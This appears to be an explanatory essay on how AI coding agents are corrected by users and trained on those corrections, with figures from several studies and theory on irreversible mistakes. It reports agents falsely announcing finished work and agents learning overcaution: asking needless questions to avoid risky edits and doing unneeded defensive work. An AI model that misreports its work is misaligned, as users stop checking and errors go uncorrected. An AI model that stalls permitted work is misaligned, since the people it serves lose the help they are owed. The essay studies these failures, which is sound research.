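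Whether users' reactions reveal a failure also depends heavily on the user. A second study by Potts and Sudhof, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), sorted about 21,000 conversations by how skilfully the user worked with the AI. Among the least skilled users, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. Among the most skilled, who took on harder tasks, the figures were 64% and 22.1%. These figures imply that a company relying on users' reactions would see failures in about 3.5% of the least skilled users' conversations and 50% of the most skilled users'. It would conclude that conversations with its most skilled users failed about fourteen times as often, when by the study's labels they failed less than three times as often, and any method that learns from complaints would likewise learn mostly from the users who complain.

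An agent's false reports can leave mistakes uncorrected, because a user who believes them has little reason to check the work. In 22.58% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, the agent had misdescribed its work, for example by announcing that a feature was finished when it failed on first use. Their share of all episodes grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although episodes of all kinds became less frequent per turn. These figures include only the false reports that developers caught.

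### When silence is not approval

Low coverage affects what an agent should conclude when the user does nothing. In the earlier example of the discarded draft, a user who wants drafts kept restores this one with probability 0.88, and a user who wants them discarded restores it with probability 0.12. If the user certainly saw the discard and does nothing, the agent can be 88% confident that discarding was right.

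Now suppose there is only a 20% chance that the user has noticed. A user who wants drafts kept stays silent with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.88, or about 0.82. A user who wants them discarded stays silent with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.12, or about 0.98. Silence then raises the agent's confidence that the user wants drafts discarded from 50% to only 54%. An agent that assumes the user has noticed will treat every unnoticed error as a success and grow more confident each time.

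### What the reported errors cost

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge the damage in each episode.

| Cost of the episode | Share | Number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.08% | about 13 |
| Effort or trust only | 90.50% | about 14,590 |
| Damage that is easy to reverse | 8.44% | 1,361 |
| Damage that is hard to reverse | 0.07% | 11 |
| Not observable in the log | 0.91% | about 147 |

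By this count, nearly all the errors developers complained about wasted their time or patience but did no lasting harm. "Hard to reverse" covers both damage that takes substantial rebuilding and damage that is effectively permanent, so the damage in some of the 11 cases could probably be repaired. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, such as a cloud service that held user accounts. About three-quarters of the easily reversed cases affected only the code the developer was working on.

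A rate based on only 11 episodes is imprecise. If such episodes occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% Poisson interval (the range of true averages that fit the count reasonably well) is about 5.5 to 19.7, which corresponds to a rate between one in 2,900 episodes and one in 820. Several of the episodes may have come from the same session or developer, which would widen the range.

Mistakes in the labels could matter much more. On a sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4 matched the experts' severity label only 64% of the time, and the two experts agreed with each other on 71% before discussion. At a rate of 0.07%, a sample of 100 would usually contain no hard-to-reverse episodes, so the test reveals little about how often the model misses one. If just 1% of the episodes labeled "effort or trust only" were actually hard to reverse, the true total would be about 157 instead of 11. Tang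 and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, and the share of hard-to-reverse episodes stayed below 2%. That supports the claim that such cases are a small minority, but 2% of all the episodes would be more than 300.

Corrections also miss losses that the developer had not discovered when the session ended. If an agent deletes a file that nobody needs until the yearly accounts, the complaint comes months later in another conversation, or the user blames somebody else. But people who discover a serious loss will probably report it. Corrections may therefore cover severe damage better than minor bugs after someone discovers the damage, but worse before then.

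The study's figures may overstate how much repair depends on users. Only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%, had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, while the developer took over in 5.52% and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. However, the study included an episode only if the developer had objected, so it left out errors that agents noticed and fixed before anyone complained. Agents may therefore correct themselves far more often than 2.99% of the time. Many of the episodes without a visible resolution may also have ended well, since people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success.

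### Irreversible calls and irreversible harm

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, more than ten times the 0.07% in the table, but the two percentages measure different things. Anthropic drew its calls at random from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Claude judged each call together with the instructions and conversation that led up to it. Anthropic checked such judgements against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the calls.

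Anthropic's 0.8% is the share of calls that nobody could take back, whether or not they were mistakes. An email to a customer is included even if it said exactly what the user wanted. Tang and colleagues started from complaints, each of which may concern dozens of calls, and their figure measures how often a reported error did damage that was hard to repair. Neither study measured how many of the irreversible actions were wrong, which is needed to estimate the chance of a permanent loss.

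Irreversible actions also seem less rare when counted per session instead of per tool call. SWE-chat contains about 2 million tool calls in almost 18,000 sessions, or roughly 110 per session. If 0.8% of those calls were irreversible, an average session would include about one. The rate may be lower for programmers, who mostly edit files they can restore. Anthropic couldn't do this calculation on its own sample because it has no reliable way to group API calls into sessions.

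### How many errors fit into the delay

If an agent makes the same error *r* times an hour and a correction takes *d* hours to reach it, the agent can make the error about *r* × *d* times before the first correction arrives. For example, an agent that misfiles 30 invoices an hour will have misfiled about 120 by the time a bookkeeper checks its work after four hours.

This assumes that the user reports the first error. If the user notices each error with probability *c*, independently of the others, the first one noticed will on average be number 1/*c*, and the total rises to about 1/*c* + *r* × *d*. With a 10% chance of noticing, the bookkeeper's company ends up with about 130 misfiled invoices. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because someone who never opens a certain folder will miss every error in it.

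The delay also determines how many errors can still be undone. If an agent makes *r* errors an hour, each can be undone for *w* hours, and the correction arrives after a longer delay of *d* hours, it is too late to undo about *r* × (*d* − *w*) of them. Suppose an agent places four wrong orders an hour with a supplier that accepts cancellations for one hour, and the user objects after three hours. The agent has then placed 12 wrong orders, and the user can no longer cancel eight of them.

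Developers at the keyboard usually face short delays before they can correct an agent. Baumann and colleagues found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and that 90% of turns took less than a minute and a half. But one turn in 1,000 lasted 55 minutes or more. In Anthropic's own, larger set of Claude Code sessions, the corresponding figure nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then fell somewhat. An agent that repeats an error once a minute can make about 50 errors in such a turn. The user must then find them, which often adds to the delay. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures in people's interactions with agents, including cases where users regain control only after consequential actions have begun or finished.

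Users can shorten the delay by interrupting, and experienced users do so more often. According to Anthropic, people with around 10 Claude Code sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The share of sessions run without any manual approval also rose with experience, from roughly 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

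That reading is reasonable, but the figures have other possible explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some newcomers may simply not have changed the setting, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions came in time. Users who watch instead of approving each action beforehand may see one too late to stop it, and even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

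People also seem to watch complex tasks less closely. On Anthropic's API, 87% of the calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

Some users interrupt early enough that nothing needs to be repaired. Claude Code can draw up a plan before it changes any files. The call that ends this planning stage makes up 0.1% of the tool calls in SWE-chat, but it was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. These users had apparently read the plan, disliked it and stopped the agent before it changed any code.

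### What a correction tells the agent

Baumann and colleagues' three kinds of pushback carry different amounts of information. A correction often supplies the missing fact, for example that the agent has edited the wrong file. A rejection, such as a request to undo the last change, shows that the user doesn't want the result, but not what the user would prefer. From a failure report, the agent learns that something is broken but has to find the cause itself.

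An interruption can be even harder to interpret. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases the user wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. An agent that took every interruption as evidence that its last action was wrong would often be mistaken.

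The cause of an error can be hard to identify even with the whole conversation available. GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause in 26.85% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, or in about half of the episodes involving faulty code. It attributed 15.36% of episodes to unclear requests and 36.49% to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction. When a request was unclear, the correction adds information about what the developer wants, but when the agent ignored a clear instruction, the developer can only repeat it. In that case the agent needs to become more reliable at following instructions, and another note about this developer's preferences may not help much. These attributions are uncertain, as the two experts chose the same cause only 65% of the time.

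A correction also responds to what one particular agent did. If a developer tells an agent that it committed a change too early, the same message makes no sense to another agent that is still waiting for permission. *SWE-WhatIf* tries to address this problem by inferring the reasons behind recorded messages. A language model extracts from each session what the user wanted, what would satisfy them, and the circumstances in which they raised each point. A simulated user then applies these criteria to a new agent and complains about an early commit only if the new agent makes one.

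*SWE-WhatIf* tested its simulated user on 89 recorded sessions, running each with one agent told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another told to avoid them. A simulated user who reacts sensibly should make things easier for the second agent. With *SWE-WhatIf*, the second agent did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23. With an earlier simulator that reused the recorded messages, its advantage was small enough to be chance. That simulator often had no message that fitted the new situation, so it accepted the work or told the agent to continue. But recovering the reasons for users' objections is still error-prone. In about half of its runs, the simulated user in *SWE-WhatIf* asked for work that the real user had never requested.

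### Trouble that returns in the next session

Tang and colleagues found that the probability of an episode in a session was 0.519 when the previous session in the same repository had at least one episode, and 0.336 when it had none. If corrections taught agents a lasting lesson, one might expect an episode in one session to make episodes in the next less likely.

Differences between repositories could produce this pattern even if no session had any effect on the next. Suppose half the repositories are difficult, with a 60% chance of trouble in every session, and half are easy, with a 20% chance. Take 100 pairs of consecutive sessions from each group:

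| | Difficult repositories | Easy repositories | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session had trouble | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Of these, the next also had trouble | 36 | 4 | 40 (50%) |
| First session had no trouble | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Of these, the next had trouble | 24 | 16 | 40 (33%) |

The pooled figures are 50% and 33%, close to the real ones, even though in this example trouble in one session doesn't help predict trouble in the next once we know the kind of repository. Real repositories also differ in how readily their developers complain, and a developer who complains more will produce more recorded episodes in every session. A difficult job that runs over two sessions would have the same effect.

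The same kinds of error also tended to return, especially mistakes in running commands. When two consecutive sessions both had trouble and the first included such a mistake, the second was about four times as likely as usual to include one. These mistakes often arise because the agent assumes the wrong operating system or command language. A developer's computer stays the same between sessions, so an agent without memory of earlier sessions could easily repeat the mistake. That would be a failure to retain the correction, but Tang and colleagues did not separate this explanation from the others.

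The comparison also lacks uncorrected errors, because developers objected in every episode in the study. We therefore can't tell from the data how often the same errors would have returned if the developers had said nothing. Corrections could have prevented many repetitions and still left a gap between 0.519 and 0.336. A fair test would compare how often the same kind of error came back in the same repository with and without a correction.

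## How corrections are turned into changed behaviour

A correction can change an agent's later behaviour only if something retains it after the conversation ends. The agent can store a rule and read it before later tasks, which leaves the underlying model unchanged and usually helps one user. Developers can also train the model to imitate the corrected output, to prefer that output to the original, or to earn a reward that depends on how users react. Training can change the agent's behaviour for every user.

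### Rules kept for one user

Agents often break rules that are in their context. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 142 cases from coding-agent logs in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction, and built 19 new tasks to which such corrections applied. Averaged over six models, agents followed the relevant preferences 31.6% of the time with no record of the corrections, 42.5% with a memory system that looked up past corrections, and 55.0% with all the rules in their context. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it.

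Compliance rose to 70.1% when a checker tested the agent's work against each rule. TellOnce automates this. After a correction, a language model decides whether the user meant it to last, where it applies and what the exceptions are. If it can, the model then writes a check and tests it on invented examples before using it. In later tasks the check can block a proposed action, which is especially useful if the action cannot be undone. After the accident with the interview notes, for example, a simple program could refuse to save over any file that has no copy. A rule about who may see salaries needs more judgement, so another language model would have to apply it, and that model can also be wrong.

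Zhou and colleagues then tested the system on new tasks without further corrections from their simulated users. It had the lowest rate of violations in all six combinations of model and benchmark, but the rates still ranged from 12.6% to 68.8%. Such rates may be tolerable for formatting preferences but would be far too high for a rule against deleting the only copy of something. The system would probably break a rule less often if a program could check it exactly.

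### Learning from edited drafts

When a user edits an agent's draft, developers get the request, the draft and a version closer to what the user wanted. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* works out how to learn from such records. Here *x* is the request and its context, *y* is the agent's draft, *y*′ is the edited version, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *y* given *x*.

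Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write what the user ended up with. Over *n* records, it minimises

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log π(*y*′ | *x*)

This loss ignores the original draft. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both versions and trains the model to favour the edited one. Its loss for each pair is

*L* = −log σ(β·[log(π(*y*′ | *x*)/π₀(*y*′ | *x*)) − log(π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*))])

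Here π₀ is the model before training, σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from π₀. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the edited version twice as likely and the original half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.22.

Reinforcement learning needs only a cost, which in this case is the amount of editing. Developers first fit a function *ĉ*(*x*, *y*) that predicts the cost of a draft. They then adjust the agent to minimise the average, over drafts it writes itself, of

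*ĉ*(*x*, *y*) + β·log(π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*))

The second term keeps the agent close to the original model. The paper analyses a cautious version of this method, which assumes the highest cost that fits the data, but does not run it because it is hard to implement.

The best method depends largely on how thoroughly users edit. Suppose a user turns any draft into the best version with probability at least γ. Editing then multiplies the distance between the agent's drafts and the ideal by at most 1 − γ. If that distance is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, thorough users with γ = 0.8 leave at most 0.1, while hasty users with γ = 0.1 may leave 0.45. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the edited drafts, so the remaining distance can persist however many drafts it is trained on. DPO avoids this limit because it needs only the direction of the improvement, but it needs more data if the logged pairs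 cover little of what a trained model might write. Learning a cost works best when the cost is simple to predict and the logged drafts already include good ones.

In the paper's experiments, language models played users who edited emails and summaries. Each user had hidden style preferences. Thorough users edited drafts to fit all of their preferences, while hasty users edited for only some. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 10,000 edited emails or 20,000 edited summaries, then measured how much a thorough user changed in 200 new drafts. The table gives the amount of editing divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

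| Method | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, hasty users | Emails, thorough users | Emails, hasty users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, supervised fine-tuning helped a lot when users were thorough but hardly at all when they were hasty, as the theory predicts. DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning in every setting except summaries with thorough users, where it did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, which may explain part of that result.

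The method in the last row kept all the trained models and gradually sent more tasks to the one whose output needed the least editing. It never performed best, though it was always close. To find the best model, it has to let worse ones handle some real tasks, which is acceptable for email drafts but much less so for payments.

### Complaints in chat logs

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that only 1–3% of users rate answers. They instead used mouse and eye movements to predict which of two answers a user preferred, and accuracy rose from 55% to 64%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Chat logs contain more direct evidence, because users who dislike an answer often say so or ask again.

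Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two large sets of conversation logs for complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to the original requests, with or without seeing the complaint, and two smaller models were trained on these answers. Training on answers written with the complaint gave better results in three of four comparisons on the short questions of MT-Bench, but worse results in all four on the longer, more complex questions of WildBench. For example, Vicuna-7B trained on one set of logs scored 6.86 with the complaint and 6.38 without it on MT-Bench. On WildBench it scored 23.38 with the complaint and 27.97 without it, compared with 26.0 before training.

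A complaint often adds a requirement that the original request didn't contain. If a user asks for an explanation of a contract and then complains that it is too technical, the improved answer will be simpler. A model trained to give that answer to the original request may learn to simplify for people who don't want that. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could lower performance on WildBench, where requests are clear and detailed, though the tasks may also have been too hard for the method to help. Feedback was also hard to detect automatically. In fully labelled conversations, the detector caught 36% of feedback messages, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Praise also doesn't always mean that a response was good, since some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request.

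Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, got better results on WildBench from similar logs. In their data, 12% of conversations showed dissatisfaction and only 5% showed satisfaction, so they built their method around the complaints. They trained with the DPO loss, using the original answer that had annoyed the user as the rejected version. In each round of training, the current model saw the complaint and wrote a new answer to serve as the preferred version. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 48.66 to 51.69, and a 14-billion-parameter model from 55.08 to 58.30. Nobody checked that each new answer was better than the old one, so the method relies on this usually being true.

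Another method uses the complaint to judge each part of the old answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message, *o*, and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word). The score for token *i* is

*A*(*i*) = log π(token *i* | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) − log π(token *i* | *x*, earlier tokens)

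Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If a user wanted only a yes or no and the model wrote a sentence, the extra words should get negative scores. After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, and its score on difficult maths and coding prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5. The smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on those prompts. The gains on harder tasks are therefore modest and depend on the model and the method.

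### Products that learn from users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains directly on what its users accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 25%. Training then moves the model's parameters in the direction of

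*R*·∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

averaged over many suggestions, where *a* is what the model did, *s* is the state of the code and *R* is the reward. Actions that earn high rewards become more likely.

In September 2025, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. The newly trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

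A bad suggestion wastes only a moment, so a small penalty for it makes sense. If a wrong action did 99 times as much harm as a right one did good, the system would need to be 99% confident before acting. Developers would have to set the penalty for such actions themselves, because a click on "reject" doesn't measure how much damage was done.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply the approach to Cursor's coding agent. By March 2026, they could collect users' reactions, retrain the agent and release a new version in about five hours. In tests on users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The agent usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so damage that a user discovered a week later would probably not have affected its reward.

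GitHub Copilot, a competing product, uses reactions less directly. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a language model grades suggestions during training, and developers' reactions help evaluate the result. The latest model, together with changes to the editor, reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10.06%, though this was not statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons. In another test, the editor stopped repeating suggestions that a developer had ignored. This reduced dismissals by 22.40% with no change to the model, so fewer dismissals don't necessarily mean that a model has learned anything.

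Acceptance can also be a poor target. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began also optimising for how much accepted text stayed in the code.

### Which of forty steps was wrong

A rejected suggestion is a single action, but an agent may take forty steps before its user complains about the result. If the reward is −1, the basic update makes all forty steps less likely, even if only step 12 was wrong. Over many tasks this tends to even out, because harmless steps also occur in runs that end well. But permanent losses are rare, so there are few runs to average over, and the agent may learn to avoid an action that had nothing to do with the loss.

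Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. People can label the faulty step by hand, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that such labels are costly and often ambiguous. *My FAULT* (2026) has a model diagnose its own failed runs and ranks the steps by how much blame each receives. A ranking scores 1 if the decisive step comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average score was 0.494, compared with 0.303 for an earlier method and 0.266 for a random order. The method still often blames the wrong step first. A language model identified the decisive steps used for scoring, and it may have made mistakes.

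A user can make the problem easier by naming the step that should change. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts a score from each reply and, where possible, a hint about what the agent should have done. "That worked" yields only a score, while "you should have checked the file first" yields both. With simulated users, the agent adapted to each user's preferences in about 10.3 sessions, faster than agents that relied on memory. That is quick for learning a writing style, but an agent that took as long to learn to avoid a mistake with permanent effects could repeat it in the meantime.

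Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training with hints at particular steps. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the error barely affects the final reward of a run with hundreds of tool calls, so Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, observes how the model's probabilities change, and trains the model towards the new probabilities for that turn only. This works well when an error message shows where the mistake happened. An email to the wrong Martin produces no error message, so someone has to trace the complaint back to the step where the agent chose the address.

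Credit is also hard to assign when an agent repairs its own work, because the final result depends on both the original action and the repair. Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, give the first action credit for the final score and the repair credit for the improvement. If the score rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the first action gets 0.8 and the repair gets 0.5. They trained a model to write programs that draw pictures, and 92.70% of its first attempts ran successfully, compared with 88.25% after the same amount of extra ordinary training. Under this rule, a bad first action earns full credit if the agent later repairs it completely. That is reasonable for a drawing program, where a failed attempt harms nobody, but if the repair takes up a user's evening, the score has to account for that lost time.

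### One user's loss, everyone's lesson

When developers train a shared model on corrections, a correction that comes too late to undo one person's loss can still protect other users. This matters most for rare mistakes. Suppose a mistake happens once in ten million tasks. Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would see it about once in 1,400 years, while a service that handles ten million tasks a day would have it happen about once a day.

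But some users still have to suffer the losses. Suppose there are 200 kinds of irreversible error, developers need five reports of each kind before they can train it away, and users report 40% of losses. Five reports then take an average of 12.5 losses (5/0.4), which makes 2,500 losses for all 200 kinds. The real total would be higher, because this assumes that the fifth report ends that kind of error immediately and for good. The numbers are invented, but varying them shows what would help most.

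| Change to the assumptions | Losses before the agent has learned about all 200 kinds |
|---|---|
| None | 2,500 |
| Users report 80% of losses | 1,250 |
| One report of each kind is enough | 500 |
| Five reports teach the agent about a family of ten kinds | 250 |
| Only half of the kinds belong to such families | 1,375 |

Generalising across kinds of error makes the biggest difference here. For example, an agent that receives reports about a deleted database, a wiped disk and a lost folder of photographs might learn to check for a backup before deleting anything. But errors that resemble no others soon account for most of the losses, causing 1,250 of the 1,375 in the last row.

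The agent might also learn from damage that someone repaired. In the complaints Tang and colleagues studied, such damage was far more common than damage that was hard to reverse. If an agent can learn the same lesson from overwriting a file that has a backup as from overwriting the only copy, most of the reports it needs could come from cases in which nobody lost anything permanently.

There is some evidence that lessons generalise in this way. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on user complaints, scores on separate benchmarks improved. GitHub says that training against explicit criteria for bad edits helped its model avoid them in unfamiliar cases, but gives no figures. In the experiments with edited drafts, the main results held when a different language model played the user, although the hidden preferences stayed the same. None of this work trained an agent on some kinds of irreversible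 error and tested it on others, so we don't know which row of the table is closest to reality.

Whether an action is safe depends on what the user intended and authorised. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that if a model's input leaves those facts out, training can teach it only surface features that tend to go with unsafe actions. For instance, an agent corrected for deleting the wrong folder might learn to avoid the delete command and then destroy another folder's contents by overwriting them. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the user's instructions and permissions in the training record.

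### Agents that become too hesitant

Users mostly complain about what an agent does, rather than what it fails to do. Suppose an agent attempts 100 small fixes without being asked and gets 90 right. If users report 40% of its errors, it receives four complaints. If it had done nothing, users would have missed 90 useful fixes but might never have known. An agent trained only to avoid complaints would therefore stop acting. Rewards for accepted work counteract this in a product like Tab, but users rarely confirm that an agent was right to delete a file.

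Cursor's coding agent developed a habit of this kind. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Jackson and colleagues want the agent to ask when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. They caught the problem because they were monitoring the rate of edits, which would have fallen sharply if they hadn't adjusted the reward.

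Lost opportunities are hard to see even in detailed figures. In 2025, after developers complained about too many suggestions, GitHub made Copilot's edit model less eager. The May release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions with a 23.2% higher acceptance rate, so developers accepted about as many as before. The November release showed 24.5% fewer than the model it replaced, with a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, which implies that developers accepted about 4.5% fewer. The suggestions they accepted may have been more useful, or developers may have missed some they would have wanted.

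Needless caution also makes an agent's work less useful. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) studied coding agents that do unnecessary defensive work. Developers would have accepted the results unchanged in 38% of runs with such work and 78% of runs without it. The study does not show that earlier corrections caused the caution.

Training can also make agents too bold. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task, so training on their ratings teaches agents to go ahead even when doing so is unsafe. The same agent may therefore be too timid with files, where users have complained, and too bold with a payment tool that has not yet caused trouble. Developers can check for both faults by testing agents on pairs of similar tasks in which the same action is right in one and wrong in the other. An agent that has only become more hesitant will take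 fewer wrong actions but also fewer right ones.

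## Why trial and error fails when one mistake is final

Agents trained on corrections make mistakes first and change their behaviour afterwards. Learning theorists study a simplified version of this called online learning. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a request and the files it concerns, chooses an action, and then finds out which action was correct. These are ideal conditions for after-the-fact correction, because the agent learns the right action immediately after every mistake.

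Under these conditions, an agent may need to make very few mistakes. Suppose there are two possible actions at each step, and one of 1,000 candidate rules always gives the correct one. The agent doesn't know which rule that is, so it takes the action given by most of the remaining rules. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of those rules were wrong, and it discards them. A tenth mistake would eliminate every rule, including the correct one, so the agent makes at most nine, however long it works.

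If no rule is perfect, theorists usually guarantee only that average regret, Regret(*T*)/*T*, approaches zero as the number of rounds *T* grows, where

Regret(*T*) = Σ (payoff of the reference policy − payoff of the agent)

Neither this guarantee nor the limit of nine mistakes restricts how much harm one mistake can do. The first mistake could destroy the only copy of a set of photographs.

### How an improving agent can still come to ruin

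If each action has a one in 1,000 risk of causing a permanent loss, the chance of getting through 1,000 actions without one is about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the risk per action would have to be about one in 100,000.

Learning lowers the risk, but perhaps not fast enough. Suppose an agent's risk of a permanent loss on task *t* is 1/(*t* + 99). The risk starts at 1% and falls to about 0.01% by the ten-thousandth task, and the average risk per task approaches zero. The chance of getting through the first *T* tasks is

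(99/100) × (100/101) × … × (*T* + 98)/(*T* + 99) = 99/(*T* + 99)

After 10,000 tasks that is about 1%. The agent's average performance keeps improving, but it is almost certain to cause a permanent loss eventually. It has a chance of never causing one only if the risks over all its tasks add up to a finite total.

Trial and error has a more basic problem when the agent knows nothing about an action until it tries it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two possible worlds. In one, action *a* earns a reward of 1 in every round, while action *b* leads to a trap, where the agent earns nothing and can never leave. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that picks *a* with probability *p* in the first round falls into the trap with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second, so its risk is at least 50% in one of them. The agent learns which world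 it is in after a single try, but by then it may be in the trap.

Some theorists avoid the problem by judging an agent only from its present position. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as any policy could from wherever it has ended up. An agent in a trap meets this standard, since nothing it could do there would help. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent certain to meet even this lenient standard in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, provided the real environment never offers nearly maximal rewards indefinitely.

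The proof shows that such an agent has to keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it tried some sequence only a limited number of times. There is a possible world that looks the same so far but in which one more try would bring maximal rewards forever. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it must try again. If the sequence destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving *k* separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^*k*, which goes to zero as *k* grows. The agent avoids eventual destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent that can do much in the real world can usually also harm itself.

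The theorem doesn't apply to every learning agent, and it gives no date for the disaster. In practice, it means an agent in a dangerous environment should leave some things untried, even if it misses something good. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives a reward of 0 before some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. Rewards count 10% less for each step of delay. Trying the risky action once at the start gives an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed try at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so a sensible agent stops trying it.

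### A mentor who can answer first

An agent can learn which actions are safe without trying dangerous ones if it can ask someone who already knows. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor. In each round, the agent sees an input *x* and either acts on its own or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action for that input, *m*(*x*), and takes it. "Catastrophe" here means any irreparable harm, large or small.

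The payoff μₜ(*x*, *y*) is the chance that action *y* avoids catastrophe in round *t*, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all *T* rounds, even if the risks in different rounds are related. Regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's, where *y*ₜ is what the agent did:

*R*(*T*) = ∏ μₜ(*x*ₜ, *m*(*x*ₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

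If the mentor would have avoided catastrophe with probability 99.5% and the agent does so with probability 98%, the regret is 0.015. Plaut and colleagues want this total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, *T*, grows, which is much more demanding than requiring the average regret per round to approach zero. They also want the agent to ask the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

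The agent never observes its payoffs. In practice, people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. If an agent guesses between two people called Martin and emails the right one, it cannot tell from the result that it had a 50% chance of emailing the wrong one. The mentor's answers are therefore the agent's only source of information.

To use an answer again, the agent has to assume that similar inputs call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation:

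|μₜ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μₜ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L*·‖*x* − *x*′‖

Here ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between two inputs, each described by *n* numbers, and *L* is a constant. The left side is the change in safety if the agent handles *x* as the mentor would handle *x*′. If *L* is 0.2 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, handling *x* this way adds at most 0.002 to the chance of catastrophe.

### How small risks add up when the agent seldom asks

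A mentor and local generalisation are not enough by themselves to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, its regret can approach 1 in the worst case. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

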